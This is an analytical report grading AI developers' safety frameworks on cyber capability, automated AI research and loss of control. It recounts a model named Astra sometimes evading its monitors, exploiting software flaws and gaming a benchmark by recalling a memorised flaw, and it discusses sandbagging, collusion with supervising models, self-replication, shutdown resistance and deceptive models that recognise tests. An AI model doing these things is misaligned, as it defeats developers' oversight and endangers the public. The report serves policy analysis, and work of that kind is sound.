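OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the main tests, in which the company's own experts asked Astra to break into widely used, well-protected software. Astra received source code, standard research tools and a goal, and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

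Astra broke through a browser's protections in 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which it did successfully in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it went from restricted access to higher privileges on a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours. In both cases Astra used previously unreported flaws, which OpenAI disclosed to the software's maintainers.

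The security company Irregular, an outside tester, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, or 38 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, solved 34, or 15 per cent. Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

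These results don't clearly meet the threshold as worded. OpenAI's own tests showed success against a browser and an operating system, whereas the first route to Critical requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". Irregular's finding suggests that it may also have had a stricter standard than OpenAI for "hardened". OpenAI chose the more cautious reading and accepted the resulting delays. Because the framework defines neither "many" nor "hardened", a company more anxious to release its model could have rated the same evidence High.

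Astra's result on one public benchmark shows why OpenAI also needed the expert tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI built a new version of the test from more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra still far outperformed its predecessor.

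#### The release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. Its framework allows release at this level if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI concluded that they did.

OpenAI considered two ways severe harm could occur: a malicious person could use the model, or the model could itself take unauthorised action. To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in one set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other systems check Astra's output and can block it, so a request that the model fails to refuse may still fail. Four outside organisations tried to find jailbreaks that would restore seriously harmful abilities, and none found one that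 met OpenAI's criteria.

The evidence on unauthorised action is less reassuring. OpenAI reported that Astra respected security restrictions better than its predecessor, and the company extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Monitoring, one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on, had therefore become weaker as the model became more capable.

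OpenAI also initially restricted Astra's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

The episode has led OpenAI to rethink its framework. In August it told reporters that it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards by stage, including containment during research, testing before internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

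### What other frameworks would have required

Astra would have been subject to different rules at another company. Google requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached Google's cyber threshold, but not before internal use or further training. A Google model with Astra's abilities could therefore have continued training without a pause under the cyber rules, although Google has separate rules for models that might undermine human control. OpenAI's written rules require stricter safeguards during development. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal testing, which shows why such safeguards matter.

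Meta's thresholds are closer to OpenAI's. Meta rates a model High if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of the company's cyber scenarios, and will release it only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. It rates a model Critical if continued development could itself contribute to such a scenario, and will then proceed with development only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels. Meta's two levels therefore differ in whether the danger arises from release or from development, whereas OpenAI's differ in how capable the model is. Meta promises to protect a Critical model's weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

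xAI has already described a response much like the one OpenAI chose. It may reserve a model's full abilities for trusted parties and government agencies. But nothing in its framework establishes when it must do so. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy would not have required a response to Astra's cyber abilities at all, so any delay would have had to come from its compliance framework or from a decision outside both documents.

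### Does defensive value justify looser thresholds?

The abilities that help attackers also help defenders. Security staff look for flaws in their own systems and often build a harmless attack to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) notes that AI in general helps both attackers and defenders, and that both already use it. Software also has an advantage over biology, because attacks that depend on a flaw stop working once the company has fixed it and its customers have installed the update.

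Google uses a version of this argument to justify lighter security for model weights. It accepts that well-resourced governments might want to steal a model that greatly helped with cyberattacks, but it recommends protection designed mainly against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It argues that automated defence and society's ability to adapt would limit the damage from a theft, so the benefit of stronger security would not justify the harm to innovation.

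The weak point in this reasoning is that attackers can move faster than defenders. Astra could build an attack on a hardened operating system in less than half a day, while hospitals and factories can take months to update their machines. Defenders also have to repair every serious flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Whoever steals the weights can remove the safeguards, while defenders gain nothing from the theft because they could already use the model. The argument would be much stronger if defenders could find flaws, fix them and distribute the repairs as fast as attackers could exploit the flaws.

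There is a better case for giving defenders access to strong models, and it doesn't depend on a looser threshold. OpenAI gives vetted defenders fewer restrictions through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Its tests show how much difference this makes:

| Type of task | Astra with standard access | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Building a demonstration attack | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
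| Authorised attacks to test a system's defences | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and repairing flaws. It fully completed only 3.5 per cent of requests in a separate test of arbitrary cyber tasks, many of them beyond what the programme is meant to allow. OpenAI thus gave selected defenders much of the model's value despite classifying it as Critical.

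Under this arrangement, a small charity's only technician may not have time to apply for access, and false alarms will interrupt some legitimate work. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. These problems are good reasons to make vetting quick and to widen access as safeguards improve, but not to raise the threshold, because a model that can break into hardened systems is just as dangerous when attackers use it, however useful it is to defenders. Developers should first acknowledge what a model can do, then consider its defensive value when deciding who gets access.

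### Grades

The table uses the same 0 to 4 scale as before and gives grades as of December 2026. The grades for G42 and Magic are based on METR's December 2025 survey.

| Developer | Cyber grade | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 1 | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025; 0 in Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | 4 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 |
| Google | 4 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 |
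| Meta | 4 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 |
| Microsoft | 4 | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2026 |
| Amazon | 4 | Frontier Model Safety Framework, listed by METR in December 2025 |
| G42 | 4 | Frontier AI Safety Framework |
| xAI | 2 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 2026 |
| Magic | 2 | AGI Readiness Policy |
| NVIDIA | 1 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment, August 2025 |

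Google and OpenAI both score 4, but their commitments differ in strength. OpenAI's Critical level restricts development as well as release, while Google's cyber level requires a safety case only for release. Of the two, only OpenAI's highest cyber threshold has visibly delayed a model, and the score doesn't reflect that delay.

Anthropic's cyber grade is the least certain because, like its grade for nuclear weapons, it depends on the wording of the compliance framework's tiers. The score of 0 for its voluntary policy is firm, so Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, all second-tier developers, have a more complete cyber commitment in their main frameworks than Anthropic has in its own.

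## Comparing coverage of autonomy and automated AI research

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, but its threshold for automated AI research is one of the most detailed. OpenAI and Google also have thresholds for automated AI research. All three companies originally covered autonomy as a risk domain but now focus on models that could speed up AI development. Several second-tier developers also cover this risk, but xAI and NVIDIA do not.

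### Why faster AI research counts as a risk

Developers list faster AI research as a risk because it could bring every other danger before their safeguards are ready. Suppose a company expects its models to reach a biological weapons threshold in ten months and needs eight months to build and test safeguards, which leaves two months to spare. If AI doubles the pace of research but the safeguards still take eight months, the models reach the threshold after five months, three months before the safeguards are ready.

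Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, warning that rapid advances could outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks. OpenAI also warns that its oversight could become too weak to keep the AI system under human control. Google says a model's research ability could reduce society's capacity to manage AI risks of every kind.

AI could also speed up safety work, plausibly enough for software safeguards such as filters and monitors to keep pace, if the company gives its safety staff a fair share of the agents. But the slowest safeguards would fall furthest behind, because hospitals would still need months to install security updates and legislatures would still need years to pass laws.

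### The leading developers' thresholds

| Threshold | What reaches it | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at up to five times the cost | Security research, logging of all critical AI development, alignment tests and internal attacks on its own safeguards |
| Anthropic, acceleration | AI progress doubles its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation | Same as for replacement |
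| Google, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Safety case; security level 3 recommended |
| Google, automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | Safety case; security level 4 recommended for the whole field |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
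| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

Anthropic's threshold formally covers any field where very fast research could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, including energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, the company tests its models only on AI research, which it considers easier to assess and closer to what they do well.

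Anthropic and Google both ask whether AI could replace researchers, but they set different limits on cost. Suppose a research staff costs $1 billion a year and AI systems could do all its work for $4 billion. That would meet Anthropic's threshold, which allows AI to cost up to five times as much as the staff. It would not meet Google's, which requires "approximately comparable" costs. Google's phrase "any team of researchers" is also ambiguous. It most naturally means every team, which is close to Anthropic's standard, but if it means at least one team, a model could reach the level by replacing a small group whose work is unusually routine.

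OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation of progress. At the Critical level, such a step would take about four weeks, which implies that OpenAI thinks it would take roughly twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

### From 9× to 81×

Anthropic illustrates its doubled rate with a calculation. Suppose that in a normal year a developer trains with three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit of computing three times as effective, for a 9× "effective scaleup". At double the rate, the developer would make two years of progress in one. Because each year's progress builds on the last, the effective scaleup would be 9 × 9 = 81×.

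Doubling researchers' output would have a smaller effect, because researchers mostly improve methods, while growth in computing power depends on money, chips and electricity. Suppose, generously, that doubling research output squares the yearly gain from better methods, from 3× to 9×, while computing power still grows 3×. The year's total is then 27×, or a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81× without faster growth in computing power, better methods would have to contribute 27×, three years' worth of normal gains in one year. The 27× total is probably too high, because testing new ideas takes computing power.

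A company could also reach 81× by buying 27 times as much computing power, but Anthropic counts a doubling of the rate only if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it and further acceleration seems likely. It compares the new rate with the rate it would otherwise expect, and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

In July 2026 Anthropic settled a harder case, in which AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose good ideas become scarcer and progress without AI would fall from 9× to 3× a year, but AI tools keep it at 9×. AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, yet the overall pace has not changed. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because the two effects might continue to cancel out.

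That is reasonable for safeguards, since safety staff would already be used to the pace of progress. But half the company's progress would then depend on AI, and the pace could jump if ideas became easier to find again. A lower threshold would give some warning. Anthropic had one in March 2025, for models that could fully automate entry-level research work. The current policy has no such threshold, although Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured ones may be sensible.

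### Is OpenAI's Critical level too late?

A post titled *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the Critical level comes too late, that OpenAI alone decides whether a model has reached it, and that nobody can measure it.

The post estimates that about three years of progress could accumulate before the rule on speed takes effect. The arithmetic is right, since seven months at five times the 2024 pace is 35 months of progress. Anthropic's example makes the gap between the two companies look even wider. If a normal year brings a 9× gain, a year at double the rate brings 81×, while a year at five times the rate brings 9⁵, or about 59,000×.

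OpenAI's framework would count a superhuman research agent as Critical even before progress sped up, and it requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach that level. The rule on speed is therefore a backstop. But it would matter a great deal if OpenAI failed to recognise a superhuman agent, and the framework gives no test for one.

On the second objection, the post notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Much of the evidence about self-improvement, such as how quickly projects finish, exists only inside the company, so access for outside reviewers matters more. Anthropic requires an outside review of its Risk Report if a model has crossed the threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee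 Anthropic, can also request a review at other times.

To make the level measurable, the post proposes a halt when METR's "time horizon" reaches two months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. An independent body could check this figure, which is an advantage over "several months" of faster progress. But it measures ability rather than the speed of research, so a company with plenty of computing power might speed up its research dramatically before its models reached two months. Tasks that long would also be slow and expensive to test against people.

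### What a company must do at the threshold

OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical is the strongest response, but the only specific measure it lists at High is tighter security. This makes the model harder to steal but does not address the faster research inside OpenAI, which is the main reason for listing the risk. OpenAI presents High as an early milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the larger investments needed for Critical, but does not say how much progress.

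Google requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached either level, and before high-risk internal use, such as automating AI research. It can continue developing the model without one. The internal-use requirement is stricter than Google's cyber rules, which exempt internal use, and it suits a danger that begins when a company uses its own model. On security, Google considers a stolen model at the acceleration level less valuable than it might seem, because much of the speed-up would come from how the company has built the model into its work.

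Anthropic's promises to delay development depend partly on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model this capable, it will delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless competitor, when faster research may be most dangerous. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but doesn't commit to it.

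### Second-tier developers

Both leading and second-tier developers already listed automated AI research in 2025. Three of the six companies for which METR recorded it that December were second-tier: Microsoft, Amazon and Magic.

Amazon's threshold is a system that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models. This resembles Anthropic's and Google's thresholds for replacing researchers, but Amazon has no separate level for accelerating their work. A model that made researchers five times as fast but still needed their direction could therefore fall below Amazon's threshold. Microsoft tracks "advanced autonomy", the ability to complete expert-level tasks without help, and includes AI research among those tasks. This category is broader than Amazon's, so it can also cover agents that work alone in other fields. Magic listed AI research with thresholds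 that it called illustrative.

Meta joined them in April 2026 but put the risk under loss of control, alongside outcomes such as models that evade monitoring. Its scenario is that new capabilities and behaviours emerge faster than the company can evaluate them. Meta tests for this in two stages:

- **Checkpoint:** the model consistently completes software engineering tasks that would take a professional at least two hours.
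- **Enhanced evaluation:** the model completes research tasks typical of a senior research engineer at Meta, or AI progress accelerates substantially from historical rates.

If the enhanced tests suggest that the model could contribute substantially to the scenario, Meta prepares further threat models and safety cases to decide whether the risk is high or critical, the two levels at which it requires safeguards.

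Meta also explains how it would recognise acceleration. Models would have to reach the top of new benchmarks within six months of publication, in several fields such as mathematics, science and work by agents. In each field, they would have to do this on at least two of the latest benchmarks within 18 months. Google uses almost the same phrase about historical rates but gives no such rule.

Outsiders could check much of Meta's rule, so it is more useful than a general promise to watch for acceleration. But if researchers published several easy benchmarks, models could meet the rule without any change in the pace of progress. The rule also can't distinguish automation from a large increase in computing power.

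xAI has no domain for autonomy or automated AI research, and NVIDIA treats autonomy as a factor that makes other risks worse. NVIDIA's approach makes sense for a harmful task such as a cyberattack, which is more dangerous if a model can finish it alone. But it doesn't cover faster research, where the first effect is not an attack or an accident. The omission is more serious at xAI, because NVIDIA says it is not developing frontier models, whereas xAI builds them and could use them to speed up its own work.

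### What became of autonomous replication

In 2023, Anthropic described self-replication in more detail than any other risk. None of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta now has a separate threshold for it.

Anthropic made the first major change in October 2024, when it turned its replication threshold into a checkpoint. A model that reached the checkpoint would prompt more tests and faster preparation, but would not automatically trigger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had chosen replication partly to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it had since concluded that the abilities in its original tests did not justify the stronger safeguards. The same revision added the threshold for AI research. The four thresholds in version 3.4 do not mention replication.

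OpenAI followed in April 2025, when it moved replication to its Research Categories. It defines replication as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. The definition excludes harm that relies on capabilities OpenAI already tracks, such as hacking. This makes the category narrow, because a model would probably need to hack into computers or evade security to spread far.

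Google's 2024 framework had an autonomy domain, but version 3.1 has none. It addresses autonomy only by noting that security measures also protect against a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company. Meta's framework includes replication in an emerging outcome about models that escape containment.

The change was sensible in one respect, because a model copying itself to another server is not a catastrophe, and Anthropic's early tests covered tasks simpler than full replication. A model that could pass them might still have been easy to find and shut down. But models have become far more capable since 2024, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed that some can get past controls and reach outside systems. Anthropic's judgement applied only to abilities "at the levels we initially considered", so it is not evidence that a much stronger model would be safe. A threshold for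 survival outside the developer's control would now be more useful than it was in 2023.

### What current evidence shows

In April 2025 OpenAI judged that its o3 and o4-mini models had not reached its High threshold for self-improvement. By the time it released Astra in September 2026, it had replaced its older tests. Models were nearing the top score on one of them, and some problems in another were unsolvable under test conditions. In the new tests, OpenAI asks models to fix real bugs that took its researchers hours or days to fix, write fast low-level code for its hardware, and improve the training of a small language model. These tasks are realistic, but the High threshold depends on how much a model helps the whole research staff, which no single task can measure.

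OpenAI's data on its own use of agents is closer to what the thresholds describe. In September it announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 workdays for each human workday, but longer running times don't necessarily produce proportionally more research. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August and rose with the use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, but computing power had also grown substantially, so the increase can't be credited to agents alone. Applying Anthropic's acceleration threshold requires this kind of judgement about causes.

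The agents also needed human help at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that in October agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them without help, up from 23 per cent in March. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Staff chose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate across all research work could be lower.

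These figures can be set against each company's threshold, as if that company's own agents had performed the same way.

| Threshold | Reached on these figures? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | No | Agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks |
| Google, automation | No | A whole team's work includes much longer and less defined tasks |
| OpenAI, High | Unclear | Agents do a great deal of work, but less reliably than a strong mid-career engineer |
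| OpenAI, Critical | No | Agents that often need help are not superhuman researchers, and the figures do not show a fivefold pace |
| Anthropic and Google, acceleration | Unclear | Task success does not measure the overall rate of AI progress |
| Meta, checkpoint | Unclear | Success is not yet consistent, and Meta tests software engineering, not all research |

Cost is not the main obstacle to replacement. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, and the heaviest use reached $23,000, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). If a researcher costs $1 million a year, or $4,000 for each of 250 working days, Anthropic's limit would allow up to $20,000 a day for an AI replacement. The median spending is far below that, but it pays for agents that assist a researcher and cannot yet take over the job.

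The rise from 23 to 46 per cent in seven months matters more than whether the latest figure meets a threshold. It suggests that a company could move within a few rounds of testing from AI that usefully assists researchers to AI that comes much closer to replacing them, though it doesn't mean that research became twice as fast. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September of the dangers of accelerating progress and called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules. He did so while OpenAI's own figures were well short of a fivefold speed-up, which adds weight to the objection that the Critical level, taken alone, would trigger the strongest response too late.

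### Grades

The table shows grades for automated AI research on the 0 to 4 scale as of December 2026. The grades for Magic, G42, Naver and Cohere are based on METR's December 2025 survey.

| Developer | Automated AI research | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | 4 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 |
| Google | 4 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 |
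| Meta | 4 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026, under loss of control |
| Microsoft | 4 | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2026, under advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | 4 | Frontier Model Safety Framework, listed by METR in December 2025 |
| Magic | 2 | AGI Readiness Policy |
| xAI | 0 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 2026 |
| NVIDIA | 0 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment, August 2025 |
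| G42 | 0 | Frontier AI Safety Framework |
| Naver | 0 | AI Safety Framework |
| Cohere | 0 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework |

Anthropic narrowly earns its 4. It says it "will" carry out the security and monitoring work at this threshold, but some of these plans come from a roadmap whose goals it does not treat as hard commitments. Its conditional promises to delay development are firmer, and they raise the grade from 3 to 4.

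Autonomous replication needs a separate grade. OpenAI and Meta get a 2 because they are still working out how to assess it. Google gets a 1 for briefly mentioning models that copy themselves to outside systems. Anthropic's voluntary policy gets a 0, although its first version would have gotten a 4.

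## Comparing coverage of deceptive alignment and loss of control

Frameworks use the categories of deceptive alignment and loss of control to cover AI systems that do not behave as their developers intend. The leading developers are not clearly ahead of others in covering these risks. Google and Meta each have a threshold with a test and a required response. Anthropic has a threshold but promises only to report on the risk, OpenAI calls most of its thresholds exploratory, and xAI has dropped a numerical limit that it published in 2025.

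### Capability, propensity and controls

Whether a model undermines oversight depends on its capability to do so, its propensity to try, and whether the developer's controls, such as monitoring, restricted access and human review, would stop an attempt.

Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a month and try to get around a control in one task in 10,000. If the company's monitors stop 95 of those 100 attempts, five succeed each month. Making attempts ten times rarer would reduce this to one success every two months, and so would monitors that stopped 99.5 per cent of attempts. But the monitors' success rate may depend on the model's motives. A reckless model makes its attempts whether or not it is being monitored, whereas a deceptively aligned one might wait for tasks that the monitors cover poorly, in which case they would stop fewer than 95 per cent of its attempts.

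Capability is the easiest to test, because testers can instruct a model to hide something and see whether the monitors detect it. Propensity is harder to test, since a deceptive model may detect that it is being tested. An assessment of controls can go out of date as soon as the developer gives a model new access.

| Framework | Capability | Propensity | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge | Described in Risk Reports | Monitoring described in Risk Reports |
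| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Stealth and situational awareness | Can be enough to clear a model | Considered in periodic assessments |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Autonomy and ability to deceive | No tier depends on it | Tier 3 depends on whether monitoring still works |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Ability to undermine safeguards or distort tests | Part of the same research categories | Safeguards must withstand what testers discover |
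| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Ability to adapt to tests and evade monitors | Example limits on two tests | Each listed outcome is the failure of a control |
| xAI, June 2026 | Partly covered under cyber misuse | Deception and sycophancy, with no limit | Oversight and agent tests, with no required result |

### Thresholds for evading oversight

Google's threshold concerns two abilities, stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is a model's ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is its ability to find and use relevant details of the setting it works in. A model reaches the threshold if these abilities mean Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. This wording is cautious because an inconclusive test counts against the model.

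This is a tracked level, below Google's critical levels for severe harm. When Google merged misalignment with machine learning research in April 2026, it set critical levels in the combined domain only for accelerating or automating AI research. This makes some sense, because a stealthy model could do much more damage running a company's research, where it could influence how the company trains its successors, than working as a customer-service agent. But a model that was excellent at evading oversight and breaking into computers, and poor at research, would never rise above the tracked level. Google's cyber threshold might not cover such a model, because Google defines misuse as harm that "threat actors" cause with a model.

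OpenAI's governance framework combines skill at work with skill at deception:

- **Tier 1:** the model completes complex tasks but falls short of experts, and it deceives only in narrow situations where testers prompt it heavily.
- **Tier 2:** the model roughly matches an expert on long tasks. It can reliably evade several kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.
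- **Tier 3:** the model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

Astra would be hard to place, because it could evade OpenAI's monitors only sometimes and Tier 2 requires a model to do so reliably. The tiers are also defined as if the two skills grow together. A model that evaded every monitor but programmed no better than a junior employee would fit Tier 1 for its programming and Tier 3 for its stealth.

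Whether a model is in Tier 3 depends partly on its monitors, so better monitors could move the same model down a tier. That is reasonable, because the danger would be smaller. However, outsiders can't check the tier unless they know how good the monitors are.

Meta lists failures of particular controls, because it found that many routes to losing control pass through the same few failures. Its main list has two outcomes:

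- **Meta can no longer evaluate a model before deployment.** AI research might outpace the company's tests, or a model's behaviour in tests might consistently fail to predict its behaviour in use.
- **Meta can no longer monitor a model in operation.** The model might disable its monitors, or adapt its behaviour so that they miss what it is doing.

Meta's testing has the same two stages as for automated AI research. In the first, one checkpoint is whether a model can selectively change its results on important benchmarks in a test designed to encourage this. A model that reaches a checkpoint then faces harder tests of whether it can recognise evaluations or monitors and get past them undetected. It meets the harder standard if it shows this ability or if Meta can't rule the ability out with reasonable confidence.

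Containment is still an emerging outcome, and Meta expects to need new kinds of tests and monitoring for it. Meta defines loss of control more narrowly than OpenAI or xAI does. People must have lost the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down a system and be unable to regain it, so an incident in which a company recovered control after a week would not count.

### What a developer must do

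After a model reaches the tracked level, Google promises to periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from high-risk internal use. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought. At the tracked level, Google may continue training and does not require the safety case it would require at a critical level.

Google can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is "very unlikely" to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. This exception is the weakest part of the rule, because a model that reaches the level may be able to get around oversight, and such a model could distort the evidence about its behaviour that Google may use to clear it. The exception would be safer if Google also required evidence that the model had not recognised the tests.

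Meta applies safeguards at its high and critical risk levels, as it does for automated AI research. It also promises to publish a description of how each frontier model should behave, which must cover honesty, accepting shutdown and not seeking power through coercion. Meta will test models against the description and publish the results. Outsiders can follow up on these commitments more easily than on most others in this domain, although the published results will come from Meta's own tests.

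OpenAI's Preparedness Framework puts two abilities related to deception in its Research Categories. One is sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a safety or capability test than in real use. The other is undermining safeguards, for instance when a model colludes with another model that is supposed to supervise it. If a model sandbags, OpenAI can respond by finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem or by assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's real ability.

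OpenAI sets a firmer requirement under cybersecurity. Once a model reaches High in that category, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because a model that can bypass monitoring and isolation could prevent the company from tracking every other risk. OpenAI has treated models as High since February 2026, so the requirement already applies. Unlike Google's approach, it takes effect without anyone having to show that a model is deceptive.

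The AI Lab Watch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the attention to misaligned models inside the company a clear improvement on the 2023 version. But it calls the proposed safeguards inadequate and objects that OpenAI does not state how confident it must be that they work. This criticism is fair, because measures that stop 90% and 99.9% of attempts would both count as safeguards, and a reader could not tell which OpenAI had promised.

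### Anthropic's argument about sabotage

Anthropic's threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It applies to models that people rely on heavily and give extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Such a model reaches the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raised the chance of a later global catastrophe. The same model could therefore reach the threshold when used as a research agent inside Anthropic but not when used as a customer's writing assistant.

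In the near term, Anthropic is most concerned about models inside AI companies that could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety. It recommends that every developer with such models make a strong argument that they will not do this. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee it, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It makes a firm promise only about what its Risk Reports will describe.

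Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should cause little harm, and that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour without anyone knowing is "very unlikely". If some misalignment remained, Anthropic expects that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It is least confident in its safeguards against unknown, pervasive misalignment, and considers them only somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm.

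The "very unlikely" claim draws on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, how Anthropic trained the models in question, and tests of their behaviour. None of these supports more than "unlikely" by itself, and combining them makes the case stronger only if they don't all fail for the same reason. For example, if two checks each miss a dangerous model one time in five, and they fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss it one time in 25. But if they always fail together because the model recognises the test, both will miss it one time in five. Anthropic acknowledges this danger by listing, as one of the argument's limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

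The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the risk assessment. Such a review may find mistakes, but it isn't independent evidence about whether to trust Claude.

Publishing the argument as numbered claims lets critics dispute some claims while accepting others, which they couldn't do with only a statement that the risk is low. However, the policy doesn't specify what Anthropic must do if a critic refutes a claim.

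### Limits on dishonesty

xAI, which considers exact scenarios for loss of control speculative, focuses on measurable tendencies such as deception and sycophancy, which is a habit of telling users what they want to hear. The dishonesty limit in its December 2025 framework used MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model states under pressure with what it appears to believe otherwise.

The June 2026 framework replaces that limit with a commitment to use benchmarks, simulated deployments, monitoring after release and tests of agents in controlled environments. It doesn't name any benchmarks or specify what result would delay a release.

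AI Lab Watch criticised xAI's approach because a low dishonesty score is weak evidence that a model is safe. A model might answer questions honestly and still take dangerous actions, and a deceptive model that recognised the benchmark could answer honestly only during the test. xAI's limit on the score was also lenient, since a model that lied in 49 of 100 answers would have passed.

Passing an honesty test may be only weak evidence that a model is safe, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one model in ten is dangerously misaligned. Of the safe models, 95 per cent pass the test, but so do 80 per cent of the misaligned ones, because many recognise the test. Among 1,000 models, 855 safe models and 80 misaligned ones would pass. A pass would therefore lower the chance that a model is misaligned only from 10 per cent to 8.6 per cent.

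The best reply to AI Lab Watch's criticism is that a failure would be much more informative than a pass. In the same example, 45 safe models and 20 misaligned ones would fail, so a model that failed would have a 31 per cent chance of being misaligned. An honesty limit can therefore identify models that need a closer look, even though it can't show that the others are safe. Honesty also has practical value because investigators often ask a model to explain what it did. The criticism is a good reason to add stronger tests, but not to remove the limit without a public replacement.

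xAI might also reply that its other rules cover much of the danger. It points out that many scenarios for loss of control assume a model with strong cyber abilities, which it already tracks under malicious use. That helps with measuring capability. But xAI's main protections against malicious use are refusals and filters, which look for harmful intent in a user's request. They may not notice a model that does something harmful while carrying out a legitimate request.

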